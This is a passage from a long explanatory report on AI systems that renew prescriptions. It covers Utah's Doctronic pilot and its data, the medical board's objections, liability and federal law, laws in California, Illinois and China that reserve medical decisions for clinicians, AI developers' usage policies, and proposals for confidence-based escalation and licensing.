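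Doctronic's application to the state cited the company's study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of cases, though its leading diagnosis matched in only 81 percent. Those patients had come with a complaint to diagnose, so the study is weak evidence about prescription renewals.

A more basic limitation of all the pilot's agreement rates is that the doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate using information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot a blood test result, the doctor might have no way to tell. State officials reported to the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a fair way to assess the AI's judgement, but the AI and both doctors could all be wrong because they relied on the same incomplete information.

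Doctors considered 69 percent of the escalations appropriate and the other 31 percent, about 9 of every 100 requests, too cautious. In a data sheet quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), the state welcomed this caution in a new system and said "we aren't rushing" to reduce it. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. The 97 percent figure came from the more cautious version, so doctors would have to review a retuned system again.

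Later figures look quite different. From January to September, Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or at most 26 percent. Nonalgorithmic reports that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained these data and that the radio station KUER published them in October.

The 26 percent and the earlier 72 percent probably measure different things. The 72 percent is the share of assessed cases that the AI approved, while the 2,317 requests may include people who asked for a drug that was not on the list, failed the identity check or gave up. If the AI was still approving 72 percent of the cases it assessed, 600 renewals would mean it assessed about 830, and nearly 1,500 requests would have ended before assessment. A service that completes a quarter of requests may still be safe, but it improves access less than the approval rate suggests.

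In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. If doctors reviewed close to 600 renewals, that is a little over 2 percent, similar to the 3 percent in the first five months. Sign-off gives doctors a chance to stop such renewals before the patient gets the drug. In phase three, the same 13 would go straight to the pharmacy. If doctors then sampled 5 percent of renewals, the sample would have about a 51 percent chance of containing none of the 13, or about a 25 percent chance if they sampled 10 percent.

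After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between its AI and its doctors as none, minor or minor-to-moderate. A third-party red team, which deliberately tried to make the system misbehave, found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

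Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company. The state has begun an independent review, but Nonalgorithmic says ten volunteer clinicians are doing it rather than an official auditor. In its three-month update, the office admitted that it had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

### The licensing board asks for a halt

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. It said patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

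State officials refused the next day. They said the pilot already met the standard of care because medical professionals had reviewed it before launch and a doctor was still approving every renewal. They added that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, that the board's role is advisory, and that it should have acted in a public meeting. They also invited the board to review the data and future proposals, and the two sides have since set up a joint working group.

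The reply is a good reason not to stop phase one. But most critics object to phase three, and the reply does not settle whether that should ever begin. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, opposes letting an AI approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time. In a letter of 13 May, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

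The board described what a renewal should involve, whereas the office, in its May memorandum, described how quickly busy clinics often approve one. If the office is right, an AI that asks every patient about side effects may be more thorough than the process it replaces. But the office acknowledges that precise national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are limited, so nobody yet knows how often the AI would be more thorough.

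Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August that public documents do not show that the AI has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes, and that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted by Nonalgorithmic). An escalation rule for poor kidney function won't help the man with failing kidneys if the AI never receives his test result. The state has told the medical board that it has tightened the pilot's requirements on medical records. If patients can still decline to share their records, the problem remains for those who decline.

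### Who answers for a wrong renewal

In its terms of service, Doctronic told patients that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services did not create a doctor–patient relationship. The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, which at $4 a renewal would nearly always mean $200.

In the May memorandum, the office objected that Doctronic was taking part in real prescribing decisions and exercising the kind of judgement for which doctors can be sued. It proposed removing the malpractice clause, the denial of a doctor–patient relationship and the cap on damages for renewals under the pilot. The state later reported updates to the terms "to clarify liability", but in late August Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that denied the relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. Doctronic carries malpractice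 insurance. The maker of the IDx-DR eye test went further and accepted liability for its system's wrong diagnoses.

The agreement may also make a claim harder to prove, because it exempts the AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic must log every decision the AI makes, but that is not the same as giving the patient a record.

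The agreement waives only state rules, so Doctronic must still follow federal law. Federal drug law requires a prescription to come from a practitioner who is legally licensed to administer the drug. Utah has not licensed the AI, but has promised not to enforce its own licensing rules. In *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, the law firm Sheppard Mullin calls that promise a significant departure from the way states normally control medical practice. A doctor who signs a renewal can count as the prescriber, so the problem is most serious when the AI authorises a renewal by itself. H.R. 238, a bill in Congress, would address this by letting some AI systems qualify as prescribers.

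The software may also need FDA authorisation, because the Cures Act exemption for decision support does not cover software that sends orders directly to a pharmacy. But the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot can therefore continue, although the agency has not found the system safe or effective and could still intervene later. For now, a small state office and the company are doing the work that the FDA would normally do before such a device went on sale.

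### Legion Health and Nolla

Utah has since approved other pilots. In October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed four, run by Doctronic, Legion Health, Nolla and August AI, and reported that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. According to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026), the new projects include prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and the state has brought in outside evaluators. Officials have asked the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

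Legion Health, which provides psychiatric care online, reached an agreement with the state in the spring of 2026 to pilot AI renewals of psychiatric drugs. Its pilot is much narrower than Doctronic's, but the two overlap because Doctronic's formulary already includes common antidepressants such as sertraline and fluoxetine. Conversation suits checking on depression better than checking on kidney function, since psychiatrists rely heavily on what patients tell them. But a patient who is becoming manic or suicidal may not say so, and the AI cannot see how the patient looks or behaves over text.

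Nolla's AI goes further than Doctronic's by issuing first prescriptions, for acne. When Doctronic renews a drug, a human has already made the diagnosis and chosen the treatment, and the patient has usually taken the drug without serious trouble. Nolla's AI has to make the diagnosis and choose the treatment itself. But acne is visible and rarely dangerous or urgent, so a patient loses little by waiting a day for a doctor to approve the prescription.

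The harm a mistake could do depends largely on which acne drugs the AI is allowed to prescribe. Benzoyl peroxide cream can irritate the skin, whereas isotretinoin capsules can cause severe birth defects. As with Doctronic, safety may therefore depend more on which drugs are allowed than on how many cases doctors check.

Nolla's pilot proceeds in stages of 100 and 500 patients, smaller than Doctronic's 250 and 1,000. If reviewers found no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 3 percent. After 500 patients with none, that upper limit would fall to about 0.6 percent. This is weak assurance for a system that makes new diagnoses, though it may be enough when the treatment is a cream.

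None of the three pilots is known to have reached autonomous prescribing. Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after its pilot began, according to Fierce Healthcare. It had probably served more than 250 patients by then, so either the state was counting by drug class or it was delaying the company's move to the next phase. The agreement's first 12 months ended in late October. The service presumably continues under an extension, since Nonalgorithmic described it as open to patients in November. Legion Health's pilot was on Bruce's list in October, but its phase is unclear. Nolla's pilot is the newest, and doctors must still review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

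## Laws that reserve a decision for a human

Lawmakers in some places have listed medical decisions that software may not make, however accurate it is. These laws specify the decision and the kind of person who must make it, whereas the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in general. Utah has done the opposite and suspended its licensing rules so that an AI could renew prescriptions.

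| | California (insurance) | Illinois (therapy) | China (online care) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved decision | Denying, delaying or modifying care as medically unnecessary | Conducting therapy and approving treatment plans | Treating patients online and writing their prescriptions |
| Who must make it | A licensed clinician competent in the medical issues involved | A licensed therapist, such as a psychologist or social worker | The doctor handling the consultation |
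| What that person must do | Consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | Talk to the client personally; review and approve any plan that AI drafts | Verify their identity, provide the care and write the prescription personally |
| Penalty | A fine for each failure; a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime | Up to $10,000 per violation | Set by other laws, up to loss of licence and criminal liability |

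### Why insurers may automate a yes but not a no

In the United States, a doctor often needs an insurer's permission before giving a treatment. The insurer checks whether the care is medically necessary, which is called utilization review, and many insurers now use software for it. Insurers denied about a quarter of health insurance claims in California in 2024, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health* (2025). Some denials result from missing paperwork or a service that the policy excludes, so this figure doesn't show how often insurers judged care unnecessary.

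The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in effect since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. State law already allowed only a competent licensed clinician to deny or modify a request for care on those grounds. Software used in the review must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, and may not decide solely from group data. An insurer therefore can't refuse a third week in a nursing home just because similar patients usually leave after two.

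The law lets ordinary staff approve a request, and its ban on software covers only denials, delays and modifications. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, which could include approvals, but it refers back to the rule on denials and modifications. The bill's history also supports reading that sentence to exclude approvals. The California Assembly's *SB 1120*, a committee analysis, describes an earlier version that would have required a physician to supervise AI decisions to approve care as well as to deny it. The final law has no such requirement.

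This asymmetry reflects a judgement that wrongly denying care is worse than wrongly approving it. Suppose a doctor requests a scan for a patient with back pain and a weak leg. If software wrongly approves the request, the insurer pays for an unnecessary scan. If it wrongly denies the request, a compressed nerve may be permanently damaged while the patient appeals or after they give up.

Denials should also be treated more strictly than approvals because a clinician has already requested the care. An automated approval carries out that clinician's decision, while an automated denial would overrule it without another clinician looking at the case. The insurer also saves money when it denies care, so it will soon notice software that approves too much but has less reason to look for software that denies too much.

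An insurer's wrong approval can still do harm, because unnecessary surgery can injure the patient and everyone's premiums help pay for it. But the law doesn't require insurers to automate approvals, so they can send doubtful requests to a clinician.

If software approves the easy cases and passes the rest to a clinician, the clinician knows that the software approved none of the requests in the queue, and may treat that as a recommendation to deny them. The law lists what the clinician must consider but sets no minimum time for the review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since mid-2026, addresses this problem more directly by requiring an insurer's medical director to use independent medical judgement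 before a denial, and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

California relies more on identifying the reviewer. When an insurer denies a request, it must explain the clinical reasons and give the treating doctor the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible for the denial. It must normally decide within five business days of getting the information it needs, or within 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. The state checks health plans' compliance during its periodic inspections and can audit the software.

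Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, argued in a statement published by the California Senate that an algorithm does not fully understand a patient's history and needs. The California Medical Association, the state's main doctors' organisation, sponsored the bill, according to its *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere with* (2024). Its members also had an interest in the outcome because they would like insurers to refuse fewer of their requests, though on this issue their interest mostly coincides with their patients'.

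### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois bans some uses of AI in therapy even if a therapist supervises them. The *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which the governor signed in August 2025, prohibits AI from making independent therapeutic decisions, holding therapeutic conversations with clients, or detecting emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan if a licensed professional reviews and approves it, but the law does not define how thorough the review must be.

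Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping. If AI helps with notes from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first receive a written explanation and consent to the use of AI. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

The ban on detecting emotions is hard to justify by the harm an error could do. If software analysed a session and warned the therapist that a client seemed suicidal, the therapist would still decide what to do, and a false alarm might lead only to a few extra questions. The law appears to prohibit even this use, which would prevent software from providing a second check on the therapist.

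The law's definition of a licensed professional also explicitly excludes physicians. Legislators probably meant to leave psychiatrists under the separate rules for doctors. Read literally, though, the law would bar psychiatrists from providing therapy, because it allows only "licensed professionals" to do so.

A larger gap concerns chatbots that people use for emotional support but that nobody calls therapy. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not "purport to offer therapy". A company could argue that its chatbot is a self-help product, much as a device maker can choose a modest intended purpose. The law is better suited to stopping products marketed as therapists, but the people most at risk may be those who confide in a general chatbot.

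The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate violations and, after a hearing, impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, depending partly on the harm done. That would be a small sum for a large technology company if the department treated a whole service as one violation, but the total could be large if it counted each client separately.

Illinois wanted its ban on AI therapy to protect the jobs of its behavioural health providers as well as patients, according to a statement quoted in Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025). Protecting jobs is a legitimate political goal, but it isn't evidence that a therapist is safer than software. The ban may also leave people who can't find or afford a therapist with no treatment.

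### China's ban on automatic prescriptions

China restricted online medicine before it restricted the use of AI in it. The 2018 measures, *互联网诊疗管理办法（试行）*, limit online care mainly to follow-up visits for some common and chronic diseases, so another doctor should already have made the diagnosis.

The National Health Commission's *关于印发互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）的通知* (2022) sets more detailed rules for online consultations. Patients must supply records that show a clear diagnosis, and the doctor must end the consultation if the patient's condition has changed. AI software may not impersonate or replace the doctor. The doctor must write the prescription personally, and the rules strictly forbid using AI to generate one automatically.

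China's ban on automatically generated prescriptions may be stricter than a rule requiring a clinician's sign-off. A Chinese regulator could apply the ban to the renewals in the first phase of Utah's pilot, even though a doctor approves each one.

The rules cover only online care, so they do not apply to an algorithm used on a hospital ward, such as the one in the Tianjin transplant trial. An AI may therefore draft a prescription for a powerful immune-suppressing drug in a hospital, but not one for ordinary blood pressure tablets online. Hospital staff can watch patients more closely, which partly justifies the difference. The rules also seem designed to stop online businesses from issuing prescriptions just to sell drugs, since they forbid supplying a drug before a doctor prescribes it and forbid linking medical staff's income to drug sales.

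In May 2026 China's drug regulator extended the restrictions to online pharmacies. Sixth Tone's *China Tightens Online Pharmacy Rules on AI Use and Prescriptions* (2026) reports that pharmacies may not use AI to review, approve or renew prescriptions. The guidelines are not formal law, but they should make existing law easier to enforce, and officials say they will suspend retailers for serious violations. According to Huanqiu's *整治处方药网络销售乱象 国家药监局发布合规指南*, pharmacies must also keep the number of prescriptions under review within a reasonable range. The report gives no figure for this limit, but having one is useful because a pharmacist with too many prescriptions cannot check them properly.

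Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2026* (2026), a legal guide written by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, says that health officials inspect online services for AI used in place of doctors. Provincial authorities have suspended or revoked licences for repeat violations, though the guide does not link any of these cases to AI. Online services must keep medical records for at least 15 years, which inspectors can check. The 2022 rules also encourage provinces to use AI to analyse whether online treatment was reasonable.

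Hunan province's health insurance authority has banned AI-generated prescriptions, as Zou reports in *Hunan bars use of AI to prescribe medicines* (2025). It requires electronic prescriptions to come from doctors certified under the province's insurance system and to pass through a platform where officials can trace them. Hospitals that depend on insurance payments therefore have a strong reason to comply.

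China may soon relax its limits on online first visits. Chambers reports that Beijing began a pilot of these visits in 2026, and that the government may merge the older measures with the 2022 rules. If China relaxes the limits, more patients will see a doctor online without first being examined in person, which would make the ban on AI diagnosis and prescribing more important.

### A bill that would let AI prescribe

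H.R. 238, the bill in Congress that would let AI systems qualify as prescribers under federal law, sets two conditions, according to the text in AGORA's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation:

1. A state statute must authorise the AI to prescribe the drug involved.
2. The FDA must have approved, cleared or authorised the AI as a device.

The second condition covers 510(k) clearance, the De Novo route and premarket approval, as well as emergency use authorisation, which requires less evidence. The bill does not explicitly require the FDA to have evaluated the AI for prescribing that drug. Under a literal reading, an AI cleared for another medical purpose could meet this condition, although its authorised purpose would still limit how a company could sell it.

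The bill alone would not allow any AI to prescribe. States could still refuse, or could authorise an AI for skin creams but not for anticoagulants. Doctronic's system would not currently qualify because it has no FDA authorisation. It is also doubtful whether Utah's agreement not to enforce its licensing rules amounts to authorisation under a statute. The bill does not require a clinician to review the AI's prescriptions and does not settle who would be liable for a wrong one.

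The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, introduced in January 2025, was still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in late July 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025). The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. A nearly identical proposal, recorded in AGORA's *Healthy Technology Act of 2023* (2023), did not become law either.

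### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

AI developers also reserve some medical decisions for people through their customer terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. Before a customer gives a patient advice from Anthropic's AI on diagnosis, treatment or drug doses, or acts on that advice, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" it and have the authority to change it. The reviewer needs suitable training or experience, and a licence if the law requires one for the activity. The customer must also tell the patient that AI was involved.

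Anthropic's policy on insurance resembles California's law. Where the law allows, an insurer may use the AI without human review to approve care that a clinician has ordered, but a denial or partial approval needs a qualified reviewer. Anthropic's earlier announcement, *Usage policy update*, limited the high-risk requirements to outputs shown to consumers. The current policy doesn't, so it also covers an insurer that uses the AI internally to decide claims.

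In some cases the policy is stricter than the law. If a company built a prescription service like Doctronic's on Anthropic's AI, a qualified person would have to review each renewal before it took effect, so the company could not move to Utah's second phase. The policy also requires that a qualified person be able to watch equipment that gives drugs and stop it at any time. The equipment must enforce dose limits independently of the AI. The Therac-25 lacked a similar safeguard. The FDA lets an insulin pump run while its user sleeps, but it is unclear whether the policy would let a pump controlled by Anthropic's AI do the same.

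OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bans customers from offering tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless there is "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Customers may not claim or imply that the AI has professional credentials. They also may not automate high-stakes medical or insurance actions without human review, and the policy states no exception for approvals. But OpenAI can grant a partner an exception after considering the proposed use and its safeguards. The policy does not define "appropriate involvement" or require the human reviewer of a high-stakes action to be a clinician.

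Both policies seem to be aimed at customers who use AI to advise or make decisions about other people. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own symptoms gets an answer that no clinician has reviewed. OpenAI's previous wording, from October 2025, banned using its services for tailored medical advice without a professional, and some people took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop discussing health. CTV News' *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice* (2025) reports that the company denied any change and said ChatGPT would continue to help people understand health information. The current wording makes the distinction clearer by referring to tools that advise "others".

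These policies also protect AI developers. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such clauses as a way to shift liability to users. A company that breaks the rules may lose access to the AI, but the developer decides whether to enforce them and can change its policy at any time.

### Fixed rules or case-by-case grading

A law that reserves a decision for a clinician is easier to enforce than a standard based on the AI's error rate. If an insurer in California denies a scan, an inspector can ask which clinician made the decision and check the record. Utah, by contrast, has to decide what error rate is acceptable and collect data to measure it before it can judge whether Doctronic's AI should renew prescriptions without a clinician's sign-off. Reserving the decision for a clinician can also protect patients before that data exists.

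The main disadvantage of a fixed rule is that it does not adapt to new evidence. If a legislature had reserved every insulin dose for a human in 2010, it would have had to repeal that law before anyone could sell a closed-loop pump, even after trials showed that patients did better with one. The FDA took only three years to create a lower risk class for such systems. Fixed rules can also be too broad. China's ban covers repeat prescriptions for both mild blood pressure drugs and anticoagulants, whereas Utah's officials proposed different rules for different drugs.

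Fixed rules make the most sense when the reason for them does not depend on how accurate the software is. An insurer saves money by denying care, and better software will not change that, so California has good reason to require a clinician to make the decision whatever the error rate. The case for keeping AI out of therapy or routine prescription renewals depends much more on how often it makes mistakes and on whether patients would otherwise go without care. Both can change faster than legislatures usually amend laws. A ban on these uses would be easier to defend if it expired after a few years or exempted systems that had done well in trials.

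## What doctors and medical boards demand of AI

American medical boards license and discipline people, so they regulate medical AI mainly through the clinician who uses it. Suppose a doctor accepts an AI's recommendation to double a patient's dose of the anticoagulant apixaban, and the patient has a serious bleed. The state board can investigate, and may order retraining, impose a fine, or suspend or revoke the doctor's licence. The patient can also sue for malpractice, but must generally prove that the doctor's care fell below the accepted standard and that this caused the injury.

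Board discipline and lawsuits both work best when a person made the decision. If an AI changes a dose without a clinician's approval, the board may have no licence to revoke, and it is unclear what standard a court would apply. In slides on medical regulation, the State of Utah acknowledges that no regulatory category exists for software that acts like a semi-autonomous practitioner.

### From a doctor's tool to a clinical role

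The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the 70 state medical and osteopathic boards in the United States. The boards' delegates adopted a non-binding policy that emphasises human accountability, training for clinicians, informed consent and data privacy (FSMB, 2024). The policy deals with AI in the practices of licensed clinicians, so a board always has someone it can discipline.

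Utah's pilot and similar schemes removed that assumption. In May 2026 the federation set up a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines for state boards (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). Two months later Public Citizen and its allies urged the federation to oppose any AI that practises medicine without clear physician accountability. They wanted every diagnosis and prescription, including renewals, to remain attributable to a licensed clinician.

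The federation of state medical boards published its recommendations in December. *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026) reports that the federation wants doctor-level standards for AI that delivers medical services itself, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription. State boards have yet to adopt the recommendations. Doctors must practise competently and answer for their mistakes. A company can test whether its software is competent, but a board can make the company answer for mistakes only if it has power over the company, which most boards lack.

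The American Medical Association (AMA) has also begun to plan for AI that does more than advise. It maintains that AI cannot be licensed as a physician, and in August its chief executive, John Whyte, said "physicians have to be in the loop", according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). But on 13 October the AMA published a framework for AI that takes over clinical functions. The framework's main principle, as reported in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), is that an AI should have to earn clinical authority with evidence and keep it by continuing to perform well. The framework calls this authority "licensure", but a footnote limits it to a defined clinical role and says it is not a licence to practise medicine.

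The AMA's positions are compatible if a doctor can be "in the loop" without approving each case. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) use a five-level scale on which case-by-case approval ends after A2. A0 software provides information, A1 software gives advice, and A2 software prepares an order that a human must approve for that patient. A3 software acts within set limits without such approval, and A4 software manages care adaptively. Liu and Liu grade each task separately, so one product could draft prescriptions at A2 and send appointment reminders at A3. They do not treat a higher level as a goal, and they want hospitals to reduce or suspend the software's authority if the conditions that justified it no longer hold.

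### What 136 prescribers would allow

*The Clinician's Veto* surveyed 136 US clinicians with prescribing authority on whether AI should prescribe without sign-off. The short online questionnaire went to email lists at several institutions, but most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system. Three quarters were physicians, and the rest were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. About 86 percent already used AI at work.

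| Prescription | Support for patients without complex conditions | Support for medically complex patients |
|---|---|---|
| Refill of a low-risk drug | 23.5% | 14% |
| Refill of a high-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |
| New prescription for a low-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |
| New prescription for a high-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |

More than 83 percent of respondents opposed autonomy in every category except low-risk refills. They were about as unwilling to let AI start a low-risk drug as to let it renew a high-risk one. This suggests they care whether a human made the original diagnosis, as well as how much harm the drug could do. The questionnaire did not define "low-risk" or "high-risk", so respondents may have had different drugs in mind.

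When the researchers also asked about escalation, about 67 percent of respondents chose the answer that they would not permit AI to prescribe without a mechanism for handing low-confidence cases to a clinician. The question offered no way to reject AI prescribing altogether, so the result does not show that 67 percent would permit it with such a mechanism.

One respondent warned that a clinic may lose track of patients' visits if AI handles refill requests. Those requests show the clinic how often it sees a patient and when the next visit is due.

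The researchers then described a patient who has a serious reaction to a drug that an AI prescribed. Respondents rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient from 0 to 5. In two scenarios the AI acted alone without reporting its confidence. In the other two it escalated the case, and the clinician agreed with it and recorded why. Each pair included one AI with high confidence and one with low.

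Respondents gave organisations more responsibility on average than individuals in all four scenarios. The gap was smallest when an AI with low confidence escalated the case and the clinician agreed. But the average for individuals combines the clinician with the patient, whom respondents held least responsible even though the patient had consented to the AI, so it understates how much responsibility they gave the clinician.

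The AI's confidence made little difference. When the AI acted alone, its maker received 0.29 points more if the AI had been confident than if it had been unsure. When the AI escalated, the clinician received 0.16 points more if the AI had been unsure than if it had been confident. The researchers interpret the second result as a sign that clinicians accept more responsibility when they can make a real judgement about an uncertain case. A difference of 0.16 on a five-point scale is weak support for that, and the survey did not test what clinicians would accept if they had too little time to review the case.

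The sample is too small and too local to represent American prescribers. The 23.5 percent who supported low-risk refills were 32 people, and 13 of the 136 respondents worked in family medicine or general practice, where repeat prescriptions are routine. The researchers also think that people with strong objections may have been more likely to answer. The survey is better evidence of which uses doctors find most worrying than of how many doctors would accept them. It cannot show whether AI prescribing is safe.

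### Escalation by calibrated confidence

*The Clinician's Veto* proposes that a prescribing AI act alone only when its confidence is above a threshold, and only if that confidence is calibrated. An AI is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 98 percent of the decisions it makes with 98 percent confidence are right.

Suppose an AI receives 1,000 prescription requests. It reports 99.5 percent confidence in its decisions on 400 of them, 98 percent on 300, 95 percent on 200 and 80 percent on the last 100. If it is calibrated, those groups contain 2, 6, 10 and 20 wrong decisions, respectively.

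| Confidence the AI needs to act alone | Cases it handles | Wrong decisions that take effect | Cases sent to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 400 | 2 | 600 |
| 98% | 700 | 8 | 300 |
| 95% | 900 | 18 | 100 |
| No minimum | 1,000 | 38 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 99.5 to 98 percent adds one wrong decision for every 50 extra cases the AI handles, and lowering it again to 95 percent adds one for every 20. That error rate might be acceptable for an antihistamine but not for an anticoagulant, so a single threshold for all drugs makes little sense. Only 5 percent of the surveyed clinicians wanted the AI company to choose the threshold. About 60 percent preferred a regulator, an independent clinical board or a body with several kinds of members.

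If the AI is overconfident, its decisions at 99.5 percent confidence might be right only 97 percent of the time, and those at 98 percent only 92 percent of the time. With a threshold of 98 percent, it still handles 700 cases, but 36 wrong decisions take effect instead of 8. Clinicians still receive the same 300 cases, which don't reveal the problem, so someone has to check the cases that the AI did not escalate.

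To be 95 percent sure that no more than 0.5 percent of an AI's most confident decisions are wrong, reviewers would need to examine about 600 of those decisions and find no errors. They would also have to check different groups of patients separately, because an AI can be calibrated on average but overconfident about, say, older people with kidney disease.

A company can correct an AI's consistent overconfidence by adjusting its confidence scores to match past results. It's harder to correct for missing information, such as a blood test result that the AI never receives.

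*The Clinician's Veto* also recommends that the AI report why it is unsure. The evidence may not favor any one of several reasonable drugs, or the AI's training data may have included so few similar patients that it has little basis for any recommendation. About 71 percent of respondents wanted to see the competing options in the first situation. Only 37 percent did in the second, and 47 percent wanted just the patient's data. Leaving out the recommendation reduces the risk of automation bias when the AI's advice is least reliable.

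The paper considers the objection that these demands are too strict. Doctors use drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, and regulators could instead limit an AI to narrow tasks and audit it afterwards. Insulin pumps support the objection, since strict dose limits are much of what keeps them safe. But a pump gets a new glucose reading every few minutes, whereas an AI that renews a prescription may get no new information about the patient for 90 days, so the AI's confidence when it acts matters more.

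The researchers argue that an AI that met all their conditions would be more like closely supervised decision support than an autonomous agent. But this depends on the threshold. In the example above, a calibrated AI with a 98 percent threshold still decides 70 percent of cases alone.

### Answering for a decision that nobody could check

Under US malpractice law, a doctor may be liable for following a harmful AI recommendation or for ignoring a helpful one. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) calls this a double bind. It is worst when the doctor has no practical way to tell good advice from bad, as with the forecasts in the Tianjin transplant trial.

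Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States who develop, introduce or use medical AI. They found no shared definition of an "agentic" system, and the systems that companies promoted as autonomous worked under near-total human oversight. This confusion makes it easier for everyone to blame someone else. For example, a company can advertise an AI that does a doctor's work, then blame the doctor who approved its output when the AI makes a mistake.

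The interviewees also thought that common tests measured technical performance but neglected safety in clinical work. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite a test of web agents that gave an agent zero whether it declined to answer or leaked a user's credit card details. A medical test with that flaw would give a developer no reason to build an AI that escalates to a clinician.

Most of the interviewees were researchers or AI professionals rather than full-time clinicians, and other participants referred some of them to the study. The interviews ended in December 2025, the month Utah's pilot began, so the finding about near-total oversight is partly out of date.

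To resolve the double bind, the AMA proposed in a liability brief on 29 October that responsibility be divided according to each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm, Nonalgorithmic reports. Suppose an AI recommends too much of a drug because it fails to account for a patient's failing kidneys. The developer should be responsible if the AI had the test result and misread it, the hospital if it never connected the AI to its laboratory records, and the doctor if the result was on the screen and the doctor ignored it.

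This is fairer than blaming whoever signed, but an injured patient could have to work out which of the three was at fault. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) warns that patients may struggle to get the records they need and that some AI companies use contracts to protect themselves.

Making the developer liable for everything would be simpler for the patient. Digital Diagnostics, which accepts liability for its autonomous eye test, has welcomed an AMA recommendation that developers of autonomous AI do the same. The test performs one narrow task, so the company can measure its error rate and insure against mistakes. A company whose AI renews prescriptions for 190 drugs also depends on patients' answers and other clinics' records, so its risk is harder to price. But that company chose to sell a service that relies on this information, which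 is a good reason for it to bear most of the cost when the information proves inadequate.

### Licensing AI like a clinician

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wants states to license companies that provide care through AI. Its model bill, the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would regulate the service instead of the code. A licensed company could diagnose and prescribe without a human supervising each case. It would have to carry insurance equivalent to malpractice cover, and the law would recognise a provider–patient relationship when a patient relies on the service. That would give patients more protection than Doctronic's terms, which denied any such relationship.

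The evidence requirement is much weaker. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of the September version, a company first receives a two-year provisional licence. It gets a full licence once its AI performs at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state does not decide on the first application within 90 days, the company automatically receives the provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Patients could therefore use an autonomous service before anyone outside the company has evaluated it.

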